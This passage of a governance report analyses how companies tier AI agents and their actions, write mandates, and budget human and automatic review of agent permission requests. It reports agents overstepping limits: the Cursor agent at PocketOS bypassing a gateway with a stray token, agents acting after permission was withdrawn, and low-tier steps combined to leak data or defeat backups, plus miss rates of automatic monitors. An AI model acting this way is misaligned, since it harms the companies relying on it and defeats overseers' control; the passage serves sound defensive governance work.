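A cap in the payment system avoids the first three gaps because every refund passes through it, whichever agent or session requested it. Catching slow losses requires a monthly total or a regular comparison of refunds with returned goods. The dollar limits that AWS previewed in December 2026 don't help with either problem because they limit what a company spends on AI models, not what its agents pay to customers (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026).

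### Harmless steps that combine

Money is easy to add up, but other harms depend on a particular combination of steps. Bahidika uses the term "tier laundering" for a series of low-tier actions that together produce a high-tier result. In one example, an agent reads a file of credentials and sends its contents out in 25 small messages, none of which looks serious enough to need approval.

The maintenance agent could do something similar without any bad intent. Suppose the company lets it delete old records without approval because the system keeps backups for 30 days, and also lets it change minor settings, including how long backups are kept. The agent shortens that period to one day to save storage, then deletes some records. When someone misses them two days later, no backup contains them. The company could prevent this by putting any action that weakens an undo in at least as strict a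 tier as the actions relying on that undo would need without it.

Rules about sequences of actions can catch combinations that someone has thought of. AWS gives the example of a healthcare agent that may send outside messages, but not after it has opened a patient's record in the same session. This rule would stop a manipulated agent from leaking the record within that session, but would also block a legitimate appointment reminder. And if the agent remembers the record, it may be able to send it in a new session, where the history is empty.

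Bahidika proposes a broader remedy, a monitor that would count changes, outside messages and reads of sensitive data over a recent period. It would raise the tier of the next action when a count became too high or the sequence matched a known pattern. Bahidika has not tested this. The monitor could stop a slow leak partway through but couldn't recover data that had already been sent, and it would miss a new combination of actions if the counts stayed low.

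More complicated rules are also harder to check. As InfoQ explains, AWS's tools can formally analyse ordinary Cedar rules but not rules about an agent's history. A company that relies on such rules has to test them to find mistakes.

### Labels that are wrong for one system

A company that labels its delete tool once and then connects it to a second database may have the wrong label for that database, because some databases only hide deleted rows and others destroy them.

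The gateway may not have the information to correct the label. Under AWS's rules for writing policies, the only request details an ordinary policy can use are the tool's inputs. A policy can treat the two databases differently if those inputs include the database's name, but not if they include only a record number. It also can't check whether last night's backup worked unless someone adds that information to the request.

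It is therefore safer to give each database its own tool and credentials and to label each combination separately. Thirty tools on 10 systems could need 300 labels, but the company can avoid some of this work by putting every new combination in the approve tier until someone has tested the undo. The labels also need review when a system changes. Bahidika wants companies to log changes to their labels so that an auditor can find out who moved an action to a lower tier.

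AWS says its rules apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so a correct label doesn't help if a request never reaches it. The Cursor agent at PocketOS used a stray token to send its command directly to Railway, and a gateway for the company's approved tools would not have stopped it. The company has to keep such credentials away from the agent or block the agent's other network connections.

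### Agent tiers, action tiers or both

Action tiers are most useful for an agent that mixes harmless and dangerous actions, like the maintenance agent. They require a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid. The literature agent gains little from action tiers because it only reads public sources and writes drafts, so one low tier for the whole agent is simpler. The refund agent has only one action that can do much damage, and it needs a limit on total refunds more than finer tiers.

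Agent tiers are better for decisions about the whole agent, such as how thoroughly to test it, which credentials it may hold and how often to reassess it. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP04 Implement organizational agent portfolio management and governance at scale* recommends a central catalogue that lists each agent's owner, dependencies, monthly cost and business value, with quarterly reviews. The catalogue doesn't list the harm an error could do, so a company would have to add that field to use it for assigning tiers.

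An agent's tier should still depend on the worst action it can take by any route, including those that bypass the gateway, even if that action needs approval.

An organisation with many different agents needs tiers for both agents and actions, but it doesn't need to label every action. With 1,200 agents and 20 tools each, it would have 24,000 labels to assign. If it tiers the agents first and finds that 60 of them can do serious damage, it can start with the 1,200 labels for those agents.

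## The World Economic Forum's written mandate for each agent

A company that has tiered its agents and labelled their dangerous actions still needs a record of what each agent may do, who allowed it and when the permission ends. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, proposes recording this in a standard document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). The World Economic Forum, which brings together businesses and governments, published the playbook on May 26 with the consulting firm Capgemini.

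Many companies can describe what an agent is able to do but have no consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular job, and the playbook addresses this problem. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) gives the example of Mona, an agent that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Duet, who works at the Forum, attributes such failures partly to unclear boundaries and loose objectives. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a mandate can't give an agent better judgment about ingredients, though a weekly spending limit would have made the mistake cheaper.

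### One mandate for each deployment

The company first writes general guidelines on what it will delegate to agents and who decides. Each ACAP then applies those guidelines to one deployment. An agent that works in two departments may need two ACAPs, while several agents that work together share one, so the literature agent's sub-agents don't need their own. When one agent calls another, the second may do only what both agents' permissions allow, so the literature agent can't send money through the refund agent.

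Employees often build small agents for themselves, and the Forum doesn't expect an ACAP for each. An agent needs one when it starts to interact with company systems, work across teams or take consequential actions. An analyst who runs the literature agent alone could probably do without an ACAP, but would need one if the agent saved its memos to a shared company drive.

The Forum also excludes workflows in which people have fixed every step in advance, which it calls automation. The refund agent qualifies only if it has some choice when judging a claim. A company that wants tiers based on the cost of error should ignore this exclusion, because it leaves the same gap as SR 26-2, the American banking guidance.

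### The seven sections

| Section | What it records | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and a named owner | Decides refund claims, but not complaints |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Online orders, customer records, the payment system |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions; checkpoints | May request refunds of up to $500 |
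| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing each limit | The payment system rejects larger requests |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required before release and before any increase in authority | Results on past claims |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what people change | Nightly totals, appeals, changes to the refund rules |
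| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Approvals, review dates and events that require a new approval | The finance director's signature |

During design, the company completes A to C and plans D and E. Before launch, it builds the controls, runs the tests, starts the monitoring and collects the signatures. It then keeps the document up to date for as long as the agent runs.

Each section has a completion test. Section D has the most demanding one, which requires a technical means of enforcing every limit in Section C. No critical limit may depend solely on supervision by another AI system. Before launch, the company must also show that it can pause the agent and revoke its access.

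### The register of consequential events

Section C includes a register of actions and answers that could have significant effects, such as legal, financial or safety consequences. Each entry has six fields: the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path, meaning who takes over when the checkpoint can't settle the matter. An invented register for the refund agent might look like this:

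| Action | Why it matters | Reversible? | Checkpoint | Approver | Escalation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay one refund | Up to $500 lost if wrong | No | Automatic check of the order and earlier refunds | Payment program | Refunds team |
| Release a night's refunds | A wrong rule could cost $1 million | No | Hold until morning; check a sample; cap the total | Duty manager | Finance director |
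| Refuse a claim | An honest customer goes unpaid | Yes, if the customer appeals | Written reason and a way to reach a person | Refunds team | Customer service manager |

The approver can be a program, because the Forum accepts automatic rules as checkpoints, especially when an agent takes too many actions for people to approve each one.

This register is the part of the ACAP closest to tiering by reversibility and cost of error. Like IMDA's lists, it doesn't record how often an action repeats, so the nightly batch gets its own row only if someone thinks to add it. A field for how soon people must notice an error would also help.

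### From risk tier to wider authority

In the playbook, an agent's risk tier affects its authority through a chain of decisions:

1. The person accountable for the risk assigns a tier, after considering possible kinds of harm, likely failures and misuse.
2. The tier determines the level of assurance, or how confident the company must be before release.
3. The level of assurance determines which tests the agent must pass and what results are good enough.
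4. The deployment owner and the risk owner sign, along with security or compliance staff where the tier requires it.
5. The agent starts with narrow permissions. To widen them, the company needs new evidence that meets the conditions in Section E, and new signatures.

The sequence is sensible, but the Forum leaves most of the content to each company. It doesn't specify how many tiers to have or what evidence each requires, and it advises companies to match the tiers to their existing risk categories. The register has a field for reversibility, but reversibility isn't among the listed decisions for choosing a tier. A company could therefore record that a payment is irreversible and still put the agent in a low tier. Basing the tier on the worst entry in the register would be better.

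The playbook defines three levels for where an agent operates: within one organisation, across organisations on one platform, or across several platforms. These levels describe whom the company has to trust, so they can't replace tiers based on harm. The maintenance agent, for example, is at the lowest level because it works inside one company, however much harm its errors could cause.

The last step of the chain, often called promotion, carries the most risk. Thousands of correct $200 refunds are good evidence of how often the agent gets ordinary claims wrong, but weak evidence of how it would handle $5,000 claims, where fraudsters have more to gain. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. Good performance may increase the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but only a new grant from a person can raise the ceiling,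 partly because the agent may have produced the evidence of its own success. The Forum's process is compatible with this because people approve each extension. For the maintenance agent, the ceiling should exclude deleting backups.

### What a low-tier agent may omit

The Forum tells organisations to decide how much detail they need "based on the level of risk". It names no section, field or signature that a low-tier agent may omit, and the completion tests make no exception for low risk. Read literally, the guidance requires all seven sections in every ACAP, and only their length varies. Some entries may still be almost empty, such as the register of an agent that can do nothing consequential.

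The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, sets minimum safeguards for every agent. They include access limited to the data and tools the job needs, basic legal and privacy checks, tests away from live data, a log of all actions, human oversight and a unique identifier. Larsen (2025), *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, sets a shorter baseline of logging, identity tags and real-time monitoring.

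Most of these safeguards take little effort and are useful even for the literature agent. But the baseline measures in the World Economic Forum's 2025 paper also include third-party audits, which seem excessive for internal memos. Beyond the baseline, the paper recommends more oversight as an agent's autonomy, authority and complexity increase. The literature agent could therefore get extra scrutiny because its work has many steps, even though its errors do little harm.

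### A short mandate and a fuller one

Since the Forum provides no low-tier example, the two mandates below are invented. The literature agent's can be very short:

- Owner: the head of research.
- Purpose: find public sources and draft internal memos, which a colleague checks before anyone relies on them.
- Permissions: read public web pages and write to one folder of drafts. Everything else is prohibited.
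- Record: keep a log of sources read and drafts written.
- Expiry: after 12 months, or immediately if the agent gets a new tool, a new credential or access to confidential data.
- Stop procedure: anyone on the research team can switch it off, and the owner decides when to restart it.

The refund agent needs a longer mandate:

- Owners: the refunds manager answers for the results, and an on-call payments engineer can intervene at any hour.
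- Purpose: decide claims of up to $500 on online orders under the published refund policy. Staff handle complaints, exchanges and any claim that mentions fraud or hardship.
- Permissions: read orders and claims, and write payment requests. The agent has no access to the payment system itself.
- Prohibited actions: change the refund policy, its own instructions or any limit; pay anyone except the original customer; split a large claim into smaller ones.
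- Checkpoints: a separate program checks each request against the order, earlier refunds and a copy of the policy that a second employee entered. It holds the night's refunds until morning, when an employee compares 20 of them with the published policy. It never releases more than $400,000 a night.
- Test evidence: the agent decides 400 past claims and gets no more than 12 wrong. The payment program rejects a $501 request, a duplicate refund and a batch above the nightly cap.
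- Monitoring: the refunds manager reviews nightly totals and appeals, and compares refunds with returned goods each month.
- Expiry: after six months, or immediately after a serious incident or a change to the agent's permissions, the cap or the morning hold. A new model or refund policy requires new tests before the agent continues.
- Stop procedure: the engineer blocks new requests and freezes the held batch, and staff take over the claims. The team rehearses this twice a year.
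- Approval: the refunds manager, the finance director and a security reviewer sign.

With 12 errors in 400 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%, provided future claims resemble the past ones. The separate policy copy, the morning hold and the cap are meant to protect against a wrong rule entered after the test, which the test couldn't catch.

### What each tier needs

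The entries in this table are also judgments. The refund agent is in the middle tier only because the payment program limits the loss from a bad night to $400,000, which we assume the company can afford. Without that limit, or with a much higher one, the agent would belong in the high tier.

| | Low: literature agent | Middle: refund agent | High: maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person | An owner and someone on call | The same, plus a separate risk owner who can refuse approval |
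| Purpose | One sentence | Tasks inside and outside its scope | The same, for each system it can reach |
| Permissions | A short list | A list with limits per action and in total | Every credential within reach and what each can actually do |
| Prohibited actions | Everything not on the list | The same, plus tempting actions close to the job | The same, plus catastrophic actions such as deleting backups |
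| Checkpoints | None before drafting; a colleague checks each memo | Automatic checks and a sample reviewed by a person | A person approves each severe action |
| Test evidence | A few trial runs | Several hundred cases and tests of every limit | The same, plus a full restoration from backup |
| Expiry | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Stop procedure | Switch it off | Switch it off and freeze pending payments | Revoke every credential and rehearse recovery |

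Every mandate, whatever the agent's tier, should state the owner, purpose, permissions, expiry and stop procedure. The permissions matter most because they justify the tier. The literature agent is low-risk only as long as it can't send messages or open confidential files, and a reviewer can't confirm this without a list of what it can do. A stated purpose makes it easier to notice when people start using the agent for something else.

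An expiry date is especially important in the low tier, where people look at agents least often. Without one, an agent that has gradually gained permissions could keep its original tier for years. A named owner can answer questions about the agent and renew or end its mandate. Even a low-tier agent needs a stop procedure, because it might overload a public website or run up a large computing bill.

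The other three items can be much shorter. A low-tier mandate can replace the list of prohibited actions with one line that bans everything not permitted. It can also omit formal test evidence if a person checks the output before it has any effect. Writing time matters too, since a company may need hundreds of mandates.

### The delegation contract

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026), published in August by City University of Hong Kong Press, proposes a similar document that is more specific about who has to sign. It is called a "delegation contract", though it is an internal record rather than a legal agreement. Much like an ACAP, its template has main fields, 11 in total, that cover the agent's objective, permissions, evidence required before action, escalation, monitoring, risk limits, revocation and renewal.

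Holmström observes that AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same. A billing agent might explain an invoice correctly and then mishandle a customer's hardship claim. Competence at the first task is therefore not a reason to give it authority over the second. Holmström considers a capable agent with no clear limits the most dangerous case, because its success encourages people to use it more widely.

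An agent needs a contract if its output can become a company action without substantial human rework. Recurring business workflows need one, but casual drafting does not. Safety-critical work, regulated decisions and irreversible financial or legal actions need a contract plus stronger testing and controls. The literature agent may not need a contract if colleagues actually review its memos. If they start forwarding memos unread, it may need one, even though the agent hasn't changed.

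Under the template, an accountable manager and a business owner sign at every tier. A technical reviewer also signs if the agent can act on its own, write to systems or use tools. A risk, legal or security reviewer signs if the agent can act on its own or the work is regulated or high-risk. The template is clearer than the ACAP about what a low-tier agent can skip. But the literature agent would need a technical reviewer's signature just for using tools, even though its tools only read public sources and draft memos.

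The contract bases its tiers on autonomy, meaning whether the agent advises, acts under set conditions, or completes routine work alone. An engineer who approved every command could therefore keep the maintenance agent in the lowest tier, even if its work was high-risk. The contract partly corrects this by requiring extra signatures for write access and high-risk work in every tier.

Holmström's completed example is a billing agent that may send standard invoice messages but may not waive fees. It must find a matching invoice record before it sends anything, and it must refer cases with a hardship claim or signs of fraud to a person. The entry for risk limits lists suitable kinds of limit, such as dollar value and customer type, but no amounts. A real contract needs amounts, because a payment system can't enforce a limit without a number.

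Holmström includes deterministic software if it has authority to act, so the contract could cover a refund program that the Forum would call automation.

### An authorised agent and an authorised action

Even a complete mandate may not be enough for a payment system to decide whether to allow a particular payment. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026) describes this gap in a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A person authorises an agent, which then acts later, when the person is absent. The agent's credentials show that someone authorised it, but not that this payment, to this customer and for this amount, is within the limits that person approved.

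Yossif explains why common tools don't close the gap. A standard access token can permit a type of action, such as sending payments, without limiting the amount or the recipient. An audit log comes too late, after the action, and the system that acted writes it, so an outsider has to trust that the record is accurate. Signed payment mandates come closer, but they don't cover actions such as exporting data or changing a configuration.

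A solution would have to meet six requirements:

- It ties every detail of the action to the limits the person signed.
- Someone other than the agent can check the action and will always get the same answer.
- If the check fails or can't run, the action is unauthorised.
- Outsiders can verify the result without trusting the system that acted.
- It works with any agent software and message format.
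- It can return borderline actions to the person without asking about every action.

The last requirement relies on the distinction between a hard constraint, which rules an action out, and an escalating constraint, which sends it to a person. For the refund agent, the $500 limit could be hard, and a customer's third claim in a month could trigger escalation. Mandates would be clearer if they marked each limit as hard or escalating.

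The requirements don't fit cumulative limits well. Yossif wants the same action and mandate to produce the same answer at any verifier, but a $500 refund may be within the nightly cap at midnight and exceed it at 3 a.m. The check would have to treat the running total as part of the action, and every verifier would need the same total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also identifies limits on combined actions as a main unsolved problem.

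Yossif, who works at Yuthent, submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF has not adopted it. The draft proposes no mechanism that companies could install, but they can use it as a list of requirements.

### Events that reopen a mandate

The Forum requires a new authorization when an agent's scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier changes, when its behaviour drifts, and after incidents. Holmström adds changes to the model, prompt, data sources and company policy, and to how often staff override the agent. Together, these triggers are so broad that a company could spend its time reapproving harmless edits.

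Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six groups. A change in any group calls for a check, but not always a new mandate. The examples and responses below apply their groups to the three agents.

| What changes | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | A new model runs the refund agent | Repeat the tests; keep the existing limits |
| Tools or credentials | The literature agent can now send email | Write a new mandate and reconsider the tier |
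| Delegation | The literature agent gets another sub-agent | Give it only the permissions its task needs |
| Stage of the work | The maintenance agent moves from testing a fix to applying it to live data | Require a separate permission |
| Trust in content | Text from a web page becomes part of the literature agent's lasting instructions | Record the source and review the text before the agent relies on it |
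| Enforcement | Someone raises the refund cap or shortens backup retention | Pause the agent until someone with authority over the limit approves |

In most of these cases, the company should repeat the tests if a change mainly affects how often the agent makes mistakes. If the change affects how much harm remains after a mistake, the company should also reopen the mandate and reconsider the tier. For example, a new credential can give the literature agent access to the payment system, which a reworded prompt can't do.

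Companies also need a way to detect changes to an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats every revised prompt or added tool as a new registration. Before each task, a program compares a hash of the agent's current definition with the hash of the registered version. A hash is a short code that changes when the definition does. Zhang and Zhang point out that requiring an exact match catches every change to what the hash covers but also blocks many harmless ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead reserves full re-authorization for changes that affect the basis of the agent's authority. The two approaches work well together because software can detect every change and a rule can determine which ones need human review.

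A hash of the agent's definition still won't reveal changes outside that definition, such as someone leaving a powerful token in a file the agent can read, or a cloud provider no longer delaying deletions. A company therefore has to monitor its credentials, spending caps and backups separately.

### Whether the permissions match the document

The most serious objection to written mandates is that writing down a limit does not enforce it. At PocketOS, a mandate restricting the Cursor agent to the staging environment would not have disabled the token the agent found. The mandate might even have done harm by leading a reviewer to assume the live database was safe.

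*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides evidence that agents' actions often don't match what was approved. Of 17 published security advisories for three agent products, 12 described approvals that didn't cover what the agent did. The other five described approvals that remained in force after the facts behind them had changed, for example because someone had rewritten an approved script.

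Santos-Grueiro also tested how five AI models behaved when their authority changed during a task. Their prompts stated the authorisation rule. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Revoking a mandate on paper therefore does not reliably stop an agent that is already working.

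Enforcing permissions when the agent acts worked much better. In one set of coding tasks, agents tried to publish 12 changes to a live system after someone had withdrawn permission. A check that covered only whether the files were unchanged let all 12 through, while one that also covered current permission blocked them all. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named that alternative, so a mandate may work better if it gives the agent something useful to do after a refusal.

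The Forum requires a technical control for every limit in Section C, and it wants ACAPs to become machine-readable so that software can enforce them. But a check based on the written limits can miss a permission nobody wrote down, like the one at PocketOS, so the company also has to compare the agent's actual credentials with the mandate. Before approval, a tester should try each prohibited action on a copy of the system with equivalent credentials and confirm that each attempt fails.

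Technical controls also depend on a written decision. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, points out that people often authorize an agent's goal without specifying its actions, and that no control can reconstruct an authorization nobody recorded. A payment program can enforce a $400,000 cap, but someone has to choose the amount, accept the possible loss and answer for the choice.

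## The cost of review and how much it covers

Approvals, tests and signatures take staff time, and adding more doesn't always catch more errors. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because their makers can see how users respond to each permission request.

### How often people say no

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

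Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is a rough estimate because Claude labeled the calls, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data.

Reviewing even the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible can take a lot of work. Suppose 100 agents each take 1,000 actions a day (an invented figure). About 800 of those 100,000 actions would be irreversible, and at two minutes each, approving them would take almost 27 hours of staff time a day. At $150 an hour, that costs $4,000 a day. Many of the 800 would be routine emails that don't need to wait for approval.

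To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. Sending people fewer requests might not help much unless the requests also become easier to judge. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

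### Why people miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents doing programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but these checks often could not have exposed the hidden defect. Participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though the share of defects they found varied widely, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review caught the defects.

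Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. The two groups overlap. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission checks bypassed. A company that counts these agents as having human approval would overstate how much human review covers.

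Experienced users may be replacing approval with interruption. In Anthropic's February data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when someone can still repair the damage, but at PocketOS it would have come too late.

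Field evidence on fatigue is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

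The agents may have improved, however, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found no measurable decline in how varied, specific or useful the comments were. The first paper recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. Both take little enough effort to be worth trying, even though the evidence for fatigue is weak.

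Tiers for single actions made protection worse in one experiment, even though they should help by leaving people with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

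| | Decided on every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 40% |
| Unwanted actions approved, out of those shown | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions they saw. Yan's design can't show why, but they may have felt that their rules already protected them. Approval tiers do little good if people approve most of what they see there. The "never" rules, by contrast, blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered, which supports having a tier for forbidden actions. They blocked every one because Yan had sorted the actions by hand. When an AI model did the sorting in a separate test, 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked got through.

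Past some point, sending more requests for review may also make an organisation less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions went to the reviewer. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the simulation can't show where the limit is for real people.

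Improving permission requests might help more than reducing their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether people could recover from the action. A company that has already labelled its agents' actions for reversibility could easily add this. People could also review the agent's whole plan before it starts, which is one of the alternatives listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single requests. Many of the users who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different approach, but they had evidently read it.

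### Automatic review

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used an automatic check by default. It works much like tiers based on reversibility. According to the earlier post, the agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because version control keeps earlier versions and lets people review the changes. A second AI model judges most other actions and blocks those that look dangerous and the user hasn't clearly authorised.

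| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The first three results come from the earlier post and the last from August, after further work on the check. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it represents only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. An outside test with deliberately ambiguous instructions found a miss rate of 81%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

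The check has a quick first stage that, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 unauthorised actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the unauthorised actions through. For the few actions that could destroy a company, using the first stage alone is probably worth the extra interruptions.

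In the experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding the testers as a second check would have reduced the misses by about 5%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if people read a rare, important request more carefully than the testers read routine ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

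OpenAI uses a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can affect. The check reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. After these denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Limiting what the agent could affect therefore reduced the amount of review far more than any improvement to the reviewer could have. The check caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their rates don't show which check is better.

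### Choosing the cheapest sufficient review

AgentRunner, a system that Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, built for business software, chooses a level of automatic review for each task. In principle, it picks the cheapest tier that is safe enough:

$$\tau(T) = \arg\min_{t} \text{Cost}(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Safety}(t) \geq \text{Risk}(T)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $t$ is a tier and $\tau(T)$ is the tier chosen. In the Light tier, a model plans the task and a gateway checks its permissions. The Standard tier adds a second model that can reject the plan. The Full tier also checks the result and tries to repair failures. In every tier, the gateway holds actions it rates as medium or high risk until a person confirms them.

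AgentRunner scores each task's risk from 0 to 1. The type of operation counts for 35%, the number of objects affected for 25%, whether the task crosses organisational boundaries for 25%, and recent failures of similar tasks for 15%. The Light tier is for read-only tasks that score up to 0.25, and the Standard tier is for tasks that score up to 0.60. As printed, the rule also means that tasks that change data never reach the Full tier. This contradicts the paper's description of that tier, so it is probably a misprint.

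Reversibility has no factor of its own. If the maintenance agent deleted a single-brand company's database and backups, the first two factors would add at most 0.60. With no recent failures, the deletion would get only Standard review, although the gateway might still refer it to a person.

Pan and Hou compared AgentRunner with two alternatives on 537 real tasks from a platform for managing chain businesses.

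| | Tasks completed | Risky actions without review | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | $0.042 | 18.5 seconds |
| Full review of every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | $0.098 | 42.1 seconds |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | $0.041 | 22.4 seconds |

AgentRunner cost 58% less than full review and let about as few risky actions skip review, though this count doesn't measure the harm those actions did. It also completed more tasks because, according to Pan and Hou, heavy review of simple tasks caused timeouts and needless interruptions.

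The saving of 5.7 cents per task would pay for about 1.4 seconds of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour. Many companies could now afford automatic review for almost every action. Tiers still help avoid delays, but they save much more money when companies use them to allocate people's time.

AgentRunner first put about 3.4% of tasks in the wrong tier, and it moved 8.2% to a higher tier partway through. The rate of unreviewed risky actions was 1.2% in Light, 0.3% in Standard and zero in Full. These actions were therefore concentrated in Light, which has the fewest checks and handled 55% of the tasks.

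### A review budget for 100 agents

In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 agents and pays $150 an hour for review. It can spend 40 hours a year reviewing each agent or vary the hours by tier.

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Lowest tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| Expected yearly loss per agent | $100,000 | $10,000 | $200 | |
| Expected yearly loss of the tier | $500,000 | $250,000 | $14,000 | $764,000 |
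| **Equal review:** hours per agent | 40 | 40 | 40 | |
| Cost | $30,000 | $150,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 |
| Cut in losses needed to break even | 6% | 60% | Impossible | 79% |
| **Tiered review:** hours per agent | 200 | 40 | 1 | |
| Cost | $150,000 | $150,000 | $10,500 | $310,500 |
| Cut in losses needed to break even | 30% | 60% | 75% | 41% |

Reviewing all agents equally costs $420,000 for the lowest tier, where review could save at most $14,000. Tiered review costs about half as much in total as equal review. Close review of the 30 agents in the top two tiers, 30% of all agents, covers 98% of the expected loss.

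If review halves the losses in every tier, it saves $382,000 a year. After paying for review, the company loses $218,000 a year with equal review and gains $71,500 with tiered review. The tiered plan still spends too much on the middle tier, where $150,000 of review prevents $125,000 of losses. If 20 hours per agent worked nearly as well there, the company should cut the review time in half.

The break-even percentages are averages, and later hours of review may prevent much less loss than the first. A reviewer might eliminate most of an agent's risk in one morning by removing a stray token. Going from 40 to 200 hours on a top-tier agent costs another $24,000, so the extra hours must prevent a further 24% of its original expected loss to break even. A company should stop adding hours when the next one would prevent less than $150 of losses, unless the agent could cause a loss that the company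 couldn't survive.

Most of the savings come from reviewing low-risk agents less. Compared with reviewing all agents equally, the tiered plan saves $409,500 in the lowest tier and spends $120,000 more in the top tier. Its success therefore depends on whether the 70 agents in the lowest tier really are low-risk.

### Agents in the wrong tier

If one top-tier agent is put in the lowest tier by mistake, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, about seven times the combined expected loss of the 70 agents that belong there. The misplaced agent gets one hour of review instead of 200.

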